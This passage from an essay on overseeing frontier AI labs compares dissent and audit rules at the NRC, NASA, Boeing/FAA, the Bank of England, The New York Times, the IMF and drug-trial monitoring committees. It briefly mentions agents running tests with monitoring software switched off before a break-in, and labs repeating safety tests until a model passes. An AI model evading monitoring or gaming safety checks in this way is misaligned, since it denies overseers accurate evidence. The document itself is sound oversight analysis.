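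Kalkar and colleagues recommend counting "insufficient evidence" as a proper result, a change that labs and assessors could adopt immediately. Otherwise, a lab can benefit from withholding documents, since an assessor who finds no fault in the remaining ones may seem to have approved the model.

Even in a very detailed report, an assessor working today can say that the evidence a lab provided supports its claim, but can't promise that the lab provided everything. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and describe the lowest as the best of current practice.

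### People who move between labs and assessors

A rule against holding shares is easy to enforce because shares leave records, but careers are harder to regulate. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage. Some people move the other way. The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists Tomek Korbak at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI.

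Assessors need former lab employees because they know which records exist and which excuses are implausible. The academics at Facebook lacked that knowledge. But former employees may also be loyal to old colleagues, reluctant to criticise systems they helped to build, or bitter about how they left. Assessors who hope to join a lab have a more predictable bias in the lab's favour, because it is unlikely to hire someone who has just humiliated it and can probably pay much more than a nonprofit.

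A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a lab and an outside assessor. It weakens these motives but also shrinks an already small pool of qualified assessors. If everyone who had left a lab within the past two years were barred from assessing it, few assessors would have first-hand knowledge of its current systems. For people leaving a lab, it might be enough to bar them from assessing projects they had worked on. A waiting period is more useful for assessors who want to join a lab, because the prospect of a job can bias their assessment of any of its projects.

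Cooling-off periods can serve two purposes that call for different clauses, so it matters which one a contract is written for. Brundage and colleagues propose a cooling-off period to keep auditors independent, while Charnock and colleagues list them among the ways to protect a lab's secrets. To protect its secrets, a lab would want to stop assessors from joining its competitors. But a contract that did only this would make the lab they had just assessed the easiest place for them to work next, which could compromise their independence.

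## Dissent rules in nuclear, space and aviation safety

Assessors at AI labs work under terms that each lab negotiates separately and can decline to renew. By contrast, nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation have standing rules, some decades old, for insiders who disagree with a safety decision. Accident investigators, auditors and legislators have studied how these rules worked, so the rules' failures are well documented.

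### A formal right to disagree at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. Its staff can challenge the agency's positions through the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme. Under rules adopted in July 2023, any employee or contractor may file a DPO, except the commissioners and certain policy appointees (NRC, 2023). A separate "non-concurrence" process covers draft documents.

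Employees normally have to discuss the problem with managers first. If that fails, they fill in a form, where they identify the official position, explain what is wrong with it and describe what could happen if the agency keeps it. They may do this during working hours. The table lists the steps and their 2023 targets in business days.

| Step | Who acts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme's manager and the head of the enforcement office | 10 days |
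| Attempt at a quick settlement | The programme's manager, the filer and the official who will decide | 10 days |
| Choice of a panel | The same people and the head of the enforcement office | 10 days |
| Review and report | The panel, normally three experts | 75 days |
| Written decision with reasons | Usually the head of the office that issued the disputed document | 30 days |
| Appeal, for employees only | The agency's top manager or the commissioners | 77 days |

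The panel's chair usually comes from another office and can't be the filer's boss or the boss's boss. The filer can suggest panel members, and the panel normally includes one of those people. The panel must ignore the filer's possible motives. It must also write a summary of the issues and ask the filer to agree to it, which makes it harder for the panel to replace the filer's question with an easier one.

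But the panel only advises. The head of the office whose work is in dispute usually decides, and has a reason to defend that work. The filer can appeal to someone more senior, but after that the case is closed and the filer has to carry out the decision. Filers can still take safety concerns to the agency's inspector general or to Congress.

When a case closes, the filer can ask the NRC to publish the file, without the filer's name if they prefer. Management decides what to release. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) said it knew of no similar agency that published summaries of these decisions and released key records at the filer's request.

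### Fear of reprisal at the NRC

The rules forbid managers from punishing filers or marking them down in appraisals, but many staff have doubted that this protects them. In a 1994 survey, only 25% of respondents thought the climate for filing was favourable, and some believed that filing was "suicidal to your career". In the agency's own study of reprisal, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with little change after 2009.

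In the 2015 survey, about 62% of employees were willing to use one of the two formal processes. About 15% were not, and 82% of those cited fear of the consequences. Although the agency's rules explicitly protect dissent, fear deterred about one employee in eight.

People who had objected were more negative. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which about three-quarters of them reported poor performance reviews afterwards. Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

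These percentages come from very few people. When the NRC released its reprisal study, it blacked out the filers' answers because the group was so small that readers might identify its members. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) uses the missing page. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, obtained it from a confidential source. The percentages suggested that nine DPO filers had answered the 2013 survey. In the 2016 survey, 100% of the filers who answered reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledged that this could be a single person.

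A 2010 audit by the inspector general is better evidence because the auditors looked at personnel records. They confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings immediately after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing caused the lower ratings. A manager's real reason is very hard to prove from outside, as with Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed the staff again, and 76% of the 2,802 employees replied. Opinions of the agency had worsened in every comparable category since 2015, although views of the dissent processes had fallen less than most. Senior managers rated those processes much more favourably than the average employee, and staff who supervised nobody rated them significantly less favourably. A lab's executives could likewise sincerely overestimate how safe their staff feel disagreeing.

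In its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the NRC said the reprisal study was not a consensus product but that the agency would act on seven of the nine recommendations. One result was a plan for neutral fact-finding when an employee alleges retaliation. Yet the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) found that the agency's nondisclosure agreements with federal employees broke the law, which requires such agreements to say that they don't override the right to report wrongdoing. Even a public agency with a long-standing dissent programme got these agreements wrong, so outsiders have good reason to ask to see the ones AI labs use.

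### How often dissent changes a decision

The NRC has published a lot about how staff feel about the programme and much less about whether it makes reactors safer. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) reviewed both formal processes on the agency's behalf and collected more than 400 concerns about them. The agency's tracking data could confirm only the concerns about delays. The people he interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the programme even if it never changed a decision, because staff should be able to state a disagreement and get a formal reply. That is a decent way to treat employees, but the public cannot judge from it how often correct objections succeed.

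In one case, the NRC let the owner of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona run a reactor for up to 62 days while one of its emergency diesel generators was out of action. Pruett, who had worked at the NRC for nearly 25 years, objected that this departed from the agency's regulations and practices. Management chose three members of the panel that reviewed the objection, and a fourth came from Pruett's list. The panel supported the approval but was not unanimous, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. The group suspects that the three members management chose decided the outcome. The majority may have been right about the generator, but because the split is on record, other engineers can judge the arguments for themselves.

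The process is rarely used. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and receives about ten or fewer formal objections. Since March 2026 it has aimed to resolve a DPO in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135. It now ranks each objection by its importance to safety and gives the important ones more resources. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) describes a workshop where former NRC officials had recommended something similar.

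A quick answer is more useful than one that comes after the plant has been running for a year. But an official can now dismiss an objection by ranking it as minor, even though its importance may be what the filer and the agency disagree about. The old timetable allowed 75 days for the panel's work alone, so a complicated objection will probably get less scrutiny unless the agency is willing to miss its new target.

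An objection that management rejects can still be useful later. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC asking for every DPO and non-concurrence about its current rewrite of its rules, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The proposed changes include dropping the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Kaptur and Murray knew which documents to ask for because the NRC has a standard process for creating them. When House Democrats questioned OpenAI the following month about warnings from its staff, they had to rely on newspaper reports.

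### NASA's safety panel before and after Columbia

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. NASA's administrator appoints up to nine members, and at most four of them may work for NASA. The panel publishes an annual report but can't stop a launch.

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about the safety of the space shuttle. He feared that NASA was putting off improvements and repairs, and that nobody would know when the margin of safety had become too thin, though he said his concern was not for the next flight or perhaps the one after that. Less than ten months later, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Blomberg had been right to worry, but he had not predicted the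 cause, a piece of insulating foam that hit the wing during launch.

After the accident, The New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants in 2001. Some of those removed believed NASA wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it wanted to bring in younger people with more suitable skills. Either way, NASA could replace most of the panel that was judging it.

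All nine members of NASA's safety panel resigned in September 2003, after critics, including the accident investigators, had questioned how much influence the panel had. They left so that the agency could start again with a stronger panel, unlike Axon's ethics advisers, who resigned over what their company planned to do. NASA appointed new members, and a 2005 law required the panel to report to Congress as well as to the administrator.

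The new panel has used its reports to complain about access to information as well as safety. In its report for 2014, it said that managers of the programme that pays companies to fly astronauts had not been candid with it. A company director with the same complaint usually couldn't make it public.

### A technical authority outside the programme's budget

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing to check for damage. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because they had not come through the usual channels. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email reminding colleagues of NASA's safety posters, which read, "If it's not safe, say so". He never sent it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

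The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its August 2003 report that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements as well as its schedule and budget. Managers who needed to meet a launch date could therefore waive a safety requirement that stood in the way. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

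NASA's first version gave this authority to named senior engineers under the chief engineer at headquarters. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, the agency moved much of it to the engineering departments of its field centres. An engineer with technical authority could then work alongside a project every day without being paid or appraised by it. This was less separate than the board had wanted, since the centres depend on the big programmes for work. But it kept the engineers close enough to a project to hear about its problems. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that a more distant overseer might not hear about them.

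NASA's dissent rules faced an important test in June 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He thought the risk to the shuttle was acceptable and that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew would have this refuge. NASA told the public about the disagreement before the launch. Both men kept their jobs, and Scolese served as acting administrator for several months in 2009.

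Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin judged the risk correctly. The episode is better evidence about dissent. Two senior insiders formally voted no, Griffin had to explain why he overruled them, and neither dissenter appears to have suffered for it. Rocha had been several levels lower and had no vote.

Outside judgments of NASA's wider reforms were mixed. In 2005, a task group that checked NASA's preparations for returning to flight reported that the agency had met 12 of the accident board's 15 conditions. Seven of the group's members added a much harsher statement about NASA's leadership and the pressure of launch dates. NASA faced similar criticism two decades later. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures in 2024 while carrying two astronauts to the space station, and NASA brought it home empty. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as its most serious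 category of mishap. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the faulty hardware.

### Boeing engineers who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new type of airliner, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check each part itself. It therefore authorises manufacturers to use their own employees for much of the work. Under the current system, which the FAA adopted in 2005, the company chooses, pays and manages these employees. Previously the FAA appointed individual engineers at the companies and dealt with them more directly.

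The company and the FAA first agree which regulations apply to a new aircraft and how the company will show that the aircraft meets them. The FAA then decides which checks to do itself and which to delegate to authorised company employees. These employees study the designs, calculations and test results, and sign on the FAA's behalf if they find that the aircraft complies. Once all the checks are complete, the FAA issues the certificate.

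An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's authorised unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX (32%). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings.

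In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised employees and found that 39% had experienced what they considered undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020. The survey covered more than the MAX and does not show that pressure changed any particular decision, but Boeing had the results about four months before the FAA certified the aircraft.

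The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. At least four authorised employees knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In 2019, a team of international regulators reported that Boeing's authorised engineers showed signs of undue pressure and needed more direct contact with the FAA. The system failed even though these engineers had better information than any outsider and the legal authority to withhold a signature.

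### The 2020 law and the 2024 expert panel

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects and give them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Supervisors who harass or interfere with them face civil penalties. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and protects their employees who blow the whistle.

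The same law set up a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people and reported in February 2024. They found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff about safety, and confusion about how to report problems. Some interviewees doubted that the reporting system would protect them from retaliation.

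Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its authorised engineers. The panel thought this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but managers could still retaliate through an engineer's salary or layoff ranking.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for a series of violations in 2023 and 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised colleague to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the colleague had found that it did not comply. It is encouraging that the colleague reached an inconvenient conclusion and that the FAA found out about the pressure. But the proposed fine is small for Boeing, which takes in that much revenue in about 25 minutes.

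### Which rules protected judgement

None of this evidence compares similar organisations with and without a given rule, so any ranking of the rules is partly guesswork. NASA's separate reporting line seems the most likely to have directly protected an insider's judgement, because Scolese and O'Connor could vote against a launch without the shuttle programme's permission. The line also covers money, which probably matters a lot, because an engineer who reports to an independent department but gets a bonus from the project still has a reason to please the project.

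A promise not to retaliate protects dissenters much less than taking pay decisions away from the people who might retaliate. The NRC promised to protect appraisals, but several ratings fell anyway. At Boeing, the experts were still worried about salaries three years after Congress tightened the law. An AI lab could let someone with no responsibility for launches set the pay of the staff who check its safety claims. Shares are harder to deal with because they tie even a well-protected employee to the whole company's success.

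The right to a written answer means somebody has to put their name to the reasons for rejecting a warning, and investigators can read those reasons if the warning turns out to be right. It doesn't stop a hostile manager or make a decision-maker agree. Answering objections also takes very little work. If a lab's staff objected at the NRC's rate, about one filing a year for every 280 employees, a lab of 5,000 would have to answer roughly 18 a year.

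Publishing dissent helps people outside the organisation most, although it may also make staff more willing to speak. Harrison reports that staff survey results at the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre improved after the centre made differing opinions more visible. Yet NASA's panel published its warnings for years before the Columbia disaster, and the agency didn't have to act on them. At the NRC, staff who fear for their careers may never file a dissent, or may ask to keep it private, so the published cases probably leave out some of the most worrying ones.

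### Dissent without a common standard

Insiders in these fields can usually point to a rule that somebody else wrote or approved. Pruett could cite regulations about backup power, and Boeing's engineer could say that an aircraft did not comply. A NASA manager who wants to ignore a technical requirement needs a waiver, which records that a safety rule has been set aside. Insiders can also appeal to someone with power. The NRC can shut down a reactor, and an airliner can't carry passengers without the FAA's approval.

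Frontier AI has little of this. The labs mostly write their own risk thresholds and can revise them, and there is no accepted method for showing that a highly capable model is safe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives employees something to cite, but the developer still writes most of the contents. A researcher who thinks a test is too weak will often be setting their professional judgement against a colleague's. Managers can reject a judgement more easily than evidence of a broken rule, and outsiders will find it harder to tell who is right.

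A lab could still copy the NRC's form. The agency accepts disagreements about policy as well as regulations, and asks only that the filer identify the official position and the document containing it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI employee filling in such a form would have had to find the document that allowed agents to run those tests with the monitoring software off. If nobody could produce one, the employee would have discovered a serious problem before the panel met.

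## Published dissent in central banks, newspapers, the IMF and drug trials

The US nuclear regulator publishes an employee's objection only after it has closed the case, and only if the employee asks. Some other institutions appoint people whose job includes disagreeing or passing judgement in public. On the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets Britain's interest rates, outside economists vote under their own names. From 2003 to 2017, The New York Times paid a public editor to criticise the newspaper in its own pages. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors its members' economies, has an Independent Evaluation Office that reports on the Fund's mistakes. By contrast, data monitoring committees, which oversee drug trials, give their advice in private.

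The table gives the main rules for each, and a case in which a protection was missing.

| | MPC external member | Times public editor | Director of the IMF's evaluation office | Data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister | The newspaper | The IMF's Executive Board | Usually the company running the trial |
| Term | Three years, renewable | Fixed; non-renewable for the first holder | Six years, non-renewable | Usually until the trial ends |
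| Removal | Only for reasons such as long absence or unfitness | On a few grounds in the contract | By the Executive Board at any time | Depends on the committee's charter |
| Access | Bank staff's briefings and data | Reporters, editors and the publisher | Most documents and staff | Results that the company can't see yet |
| Publication | Own vote, by name | A column that editors couldn't change | Reports, alongside management's reply | Normally nothing during the trial |
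| When a protection was missing | With reappointment possible, new members may have exaggerated their disagreement | Nothing protected the post itself, and the publisher abolished it | Without full access, evaluators learned of an important commitment by chance | A company revealed early results, and the trial ended without a clear answer |

### Votes by name at the Bank of England

Five of the MPC's nine members are Bank officials. The other four are external members, whom the Chancellor appoints for their expertise. After a discussion, the Governor proposes the interest rate most likely to win a majority, and each member either agrees or names another rate. The Bank publishes every member's vote, but its minutes mostly don't attribute arguments to individuals.

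Disagreement is normal on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC). In *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, Hansen and McMahon (2010) report that at least one member voted against the majority at 64% of the 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. By comparison, independent directors of Chinese companies dissented at about 0.6% of board meetings. Harris and Spencer (2008), in *Decade of Dissent*, counted the MPC's dissenting votes from June 1997 to May 2007.

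| Members | Votes cast | Dissents for a lower rate | Dissents for a higher rate | Dissents as a share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank officials | 591 | 10 | 41 | 9% |
| External members | 466 | 73 | 29 | 22% |

External members dissented about two and a half times as often as officials, mostly for lower rates. But four of the 14 external members cast 51 of the group's 73 dissenting votes for lower rates, and six of the 14 dissented more often for higher rates than for lower ones. External members have also dissented in both directions since then. In December 2022, two opposed any rise in rates while a third wanted a bigger rise than the majority did.

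A later version of this research, *A decade of dissent* by Harris, Levine and Spencer (2011), concludes that members' career backgrounds and the political route of their appointment had negligible effects on their votes, and that dividing them into insiders and outsiders is too simple. Dissent also didn't stop Mervyn King's promotion to Governor in 2003, though by then he had cast more dissenting votes for higher rates than any other member.

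Dissent by external members seems to contain useful information. *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2009) found that it helped forecast later changes in interest rates, while dissent by internal members did not. This is suggestive, but a member who always wants lower rates will seem to have predicted any cut.

Hansen and McMahon tried to separate information from such preferences. They used a survey of 30 to 50 economists at financial firms to measure the conventional view before each meeting. A member who knows nothing beyond that view will tend to follow it, while one with different information will sometimes vote against it, for higher or lower rates. A member who prefers low rates will tend to vote for them regardless of the survey results.

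By one estimate, external members both preferred lower rates and had more information that wasn't already part of the conventional view. When that view gave a 75% chance that the higher of two rates was right, a typical official had a 98% chance of voting for the higher rate and a typical external member a 75% chance. Officials shape the Bank's published forecasts, so the conventional view among outside economists already includes much of what officials think. External members therefore didn't necessarily know more overall.

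Some external members may also have disagreed in order to look expert. In January 2000 one external member, Willem Buiter, wrote an open letter urging the Chancellor to limit external members to a single term, to protect "both the appearance and the substance of independence". The Chancellor reappointed nobody from the original external group, and new members had little reason to expect a second term until he reappointed Stephen Nickell in early 2003. During those three years, first-year external members stayed much closer to conventional wisdom than they did at other times. Officials showed no similar change.

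The main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though another measure of members' prior beliefs gives a clearer result. Only about five new external members served in those years, so their personalities could explain some of the difference.

If the finding is right, the hope of reappointment made these economists disagree more, whereas first-term directors in China seemed to disagree less. This is probably because the Chancellor wants a fresh view from external members, while Chinese directors need the support of the managers they oversee. A renewable term encourages members to behave as the appointer likes. A single term removes that incentive, though a member may still want to impress a future employer.

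A single term also needs to be long enough for disagreement to emerge. In the earlier paper *Delayed Doves*, Hansen and McMahon found that external members at first voted for much the same interest rates as officials, then began to favour lower ones after about a year. Berk (2011), in *The dynamic voting patterns of the Bank of England's MPC*, found a difference only in the third and final year. By either finding, a one-year appointment would have ended before most of the disagreement began.

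There is much less research on whether open dissent has damaged the Bank's authority, as it might by making decisions look arbitrary or encouraging politicians to attack them. Earlier work by Gerlach-Kristen, which Hansen and McMahon cite, suggests that investors treat dissent as information about future rates. In August 2025 the committee had to vote twice to reach a five-to-four majority for cutting rates, and the cut took effect as usual. Governments of both main parties have kept the system since 1997, so any harm has evidently been tolerable.

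It probably helps that external members can't win a vote alone, so the Bank can publish dissent without giving dissenters control. *The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* reports that officials tend to vote as a bloc and are on the winning side more often, and argues that the system favours their choices.

### The public editor of The New York Times

The Times created the post of public editor after discovering in 2003 that a reporter, Jayson Blair, had invented or copied parts of his articles. Six people held the post, all from outside the paper. Robinson (2017) interviewed them for *The Public Editor's Club at The New York Times*.

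Daniel Okrent, the first public editor of the New York Times, insisted on a non-renewable term so that readers would know he wasn't being nice to the paper to keep his job. At the Times, only a copy editor he had approved saw his columns before publication, though a friend at a magazine also read them in advance. The contract of Clark Hoyt, the third public editor, let the Times dismiss him only for doing no work or for breaking its written ethics rules.

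The public editor could question any reporter or editor. Okrent said one phone call sometimes settled a complaint, because the reporter could play him a tape. Hoyt showed each column before publication to the people he wrote about. He says this caught a few errors and sometimes led him to change wording, but never a basic judgement.

A contract couldn't protect public editors from their own sympathies. Barney Calame, the second public editor at the Times, examined how a reporter there had dealt with a young man at the centre of a major story about online pornography. Colleagues thought the story might win a Pulitzer Prize, and Calame wondered whether he wanted to spoil its chances. He later said his first column about it had been a little soft. After news broke that the reporter had paid the young man $2,000, Calame covered the controversy in detail.

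Editors often fought back in public. When Liz Spayd, the last public editor, asked whether the Times had been too timid in reporting on Donald Trump's links with Russia, its executive editor, Dean Baquet, said that her column was "not journalism" and that she hadn't understood the story. Such replies were unpleasant for the public editor but useful to readers, who could compare the two accounts.

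It is unclear how much public editors changed the paper. Margaret Sullivan, Spayd's predecessor, repeatedly criticised its heavy use of anonymous sources, and the Times tightened its rules on them in March 2016. But the paper had also recently made serious errors in two front-page stories that relied on such sources, and those errors could have led to new rules without her. Spayd told Robinson that she couldn't point to any really big change that public editors had brought about.

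It is also unknown whether the columns made readers trust the Times more. A Gallup poll near the end of this period found that about 32% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media. That figure covers all news organisations, most of which had no public editor, so it can't show whether the post helped. Several of the six public editors believed the post demonstrated the paper's integrity, but they had a reason to think so because they had held it themselves.

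The Times abolished the post in May 2017. Spayd had served less than a year and had expected to stay until the summer of 2018, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is eliminating the position of public editor* (2017). The publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, told staff that readers and social media followers now "collectively serve as a modern watchdog" (Poynter, 2017).

People on Twitter couldn't ask a reporter to play them the tape, and the paper had no duty to answer them, though Sulzberger was right that the internet had produced plenty of critics. The Times cut the public editor's post amid other job cuts, so money may have been part of the reason. Sullivan thought the post had been "a burr under the saddle for the powers that be", according to Fox Business' *Among the job cuts at The New York Times, the public editor*. The public editor's contract made it hard for the Times to dismiss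 a critic over a column, but nothing obliged the paper to keep the post.

### The IMF's evaluation office

The IMF gave its internal critic, the Independent Evaluation Office, stronger guarantees of independence. The office's *Terms of Reference* limits the director to one six-year term, which the Executive Board can extend by at most a year. The director can't join the IMF's regular staff afterwards. The director chooses the office's staff and controls the text of its reports, which the IMF normally publishes with management's comments.

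The director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office could originally serve a four-year term, with a possible extension of three years. The Board changed this in 2004. Lissakers, Husain and Woods (2006) approved of the change in their *Report of the External Evaluation of the Independent Evaluation Office*, because a director hoping for a second term might have softened criticism of the Board and management.

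Other staff in the evaluation office have weaker protection from career pressure. IMF employees who work there for up to six years have a right to return to their old department or an equivalent job, and outside hires can join the IMF after three years. When Lissakers and colleagues surveyed IMF staff, only 11% thought a period in the office would help their careers, and 60% of senior staff thought it would not.

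The office's 2004 report on Argentina's financial crisis showed the limits of its independence. Lissakers and colleagues compared a draft with the published version. The draft's summary of the mistakes made before the currency collapsed focused on IMF staff and management, while the published summary focused on the Argentine authorities. Management could comment on the draft but had no right to change it. The reviewers concluded that the office had accommodated management and staff anyway, and that readers could learn less from the report as a result.

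The evaluators also had trouble getting information. The office's staff said they learned only by chance that Argentina had promised to discuss alternative policies if its reserves fell below a certain level. In 2002 the IMF's managing director had told IMF staff that they didn't have to give the office certain confidential communications among top managers or with senior government officials. Management told the reviewers that there was no such understanding with Argentina, although it hadn't disputed the point when the Board discussed the report.

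The office was much blunter in 2011, when it explained why the IMF had failed to warn of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Iceland was one of the worst cases. Its banks had grown from about the size of its annual output in 2003 to almost ten times that size, yet in 2007 IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". Its three largest banks collapsed the next year.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, so missing data was not the main problem. It put more blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its shared assumptions. Most of the staff concerned were macroeconomists who believed that financial markets would largely correct themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis. They also deferred to the American and British authorities, whose expertise and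 access to banking data impressed them.

Self-censorship made this worse. Several senior staff told the evaluators that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", whereas nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. Raghuram Rajan was the IMF's chief economist when he raised concerns about financial risks in 2005, but even his concerns did not influence the Fund's main reports.

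After a disaster, people may prefer to tell interviewers that they were afraid to speak than to admit that they saw nothing coming. In a reply printed with the report, IMF staff said that they had mentioned many of the weaknesses but misjudged how much these threatened the whole financial system (IMF, 2011). Some staff may have been afraid to speak, while others misjudged the danger. An outsider would have struggled to collect this evidence without the office's right to interview staff and its ability to promise them anonymity.

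The report came more than two years after the worst of the crisis. The office must avoid interfering with current operations, and according to the 2024 outside review, this rule is so vague that it can delay or prevent evaluations. Delay would matter more at a lab about to release a dangerous model than it does at an institution trying to learn from an old mistake.

Outside panels have reviewed the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office four times. In *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*, García-Silva, Sembene and Jin (2024) write that people have consistently seen the office as independent, but that the IMF has repeatedly been weak at following up on the office's recommendations. In their survey, 63% of outside respondents said the office had strengthened the IMF's credibility. This is weak evidence, because only about 10% to 15% of those surveyed replied and the office had supplied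 the list of outside contacts.

All three members of that panel had served on the IMF's Executive Board (IMF, 2024). The office's current director, Pablo Moreno, was also a Board member when the Board chose him, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF's Independent Evaluation Office appoints new director and releases 2023 work plan* (2022). Board members know how the IMF works, but the Board also approves the Fund's loans and so is partly responsible for the decisions under review. The rules limit which jobs a director can take next but do not address previous jobs.

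### Confidential advice in drug trials

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug, and the company doesn't know how those patients are doing compared with the others. A data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians reviews that comparison several times during the trial and advises the company whether to continue, change or stop it. The company usually picks and pays the members, but normally excludes people with a large financial stake in the outcome.

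These committees can be very influential. In December 2006, the committee for a 15,000-patient trial of torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug, reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, but it stopped the trial within a day of getting the committee's advice. The committee didn't need to persuade the public, because the death count was clear and Pfizer would have had to show regulators the same figures later.

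Keeping early results secret protects the trial itself. If they leak, patients may drop out or doctors may treat them differently. Early results are also often misleading. In a 2015 patent, the maker of the weight-loss drug Contrave revealed that patients taking it had suffered about 41% fewer serious heart problems a quarter of the way through a safety trial. By the halfway point, most of the apparent benefit had disappeared. The researchers leading the trial recommended ending it early because the disclosure had compromised it, and doctors never got a reliable answer from it about the drug's effect on the heart.

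Committees also agree in advance how strong the evidence must be before they recommend stopping a trial. If a drug has no effect and a committee checks the trial's accumulated results five times, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Statisticians therefore set a stricter standard for the early checks. An AI lab that repeats a safety test until a model passes has a similar problem, and could also set its standard before testing starts.

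Confidential advice is less useful when a company misdescribes the results. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board told the company and the US government agencies involved that the announcement might rely on outdated figures, and one of the agencies made the concern public within a day. Two days later AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The correction was small, but it came quickly because the board could tell a public agency that was willing to publicize its concern.

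### Choosing between public and confidential criticism

Confidential advice suits urgent decisions based on evidence that would cause harm if released. Public criticism makes it easier for outsiders to judge the critics. Anyone can compare ten years of an MPC member's votes with later inflation, but the public usually can't tell whether a drug trial's monitoring committee missed an early danger.

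Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards should stay secret, but an AI lab's safety committee could publish a vote of three to one for delaying a release without revealing them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested two delays, and the public learned of them only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit. Published votes would have revealed these delays sooner and shown whether any member wanted a delay that the committee rejected.

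Publishing a committee's full discussions could discourage dissent. Harris and Spencer cite research by Meade and Stasavage suggesting that members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became less likely to voice dissent once they knew their meeting transcripts would be published. The MPC compromises by publishing votes by name but leaving most of the discussion unattributed. A lab's committee could do the same, although executives might still become more careful about what they told its members.

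Private criticism works only if somebody outside the company can act on it. Drug companies need regulators' approval, and AstraZeneca's monitors could appeal to a government agency. OpenAI's well-being advisers had no comparable agency to appeal to when they unanimously opposed its plans for erotica, so their objection stayed private until somebody leaked it.

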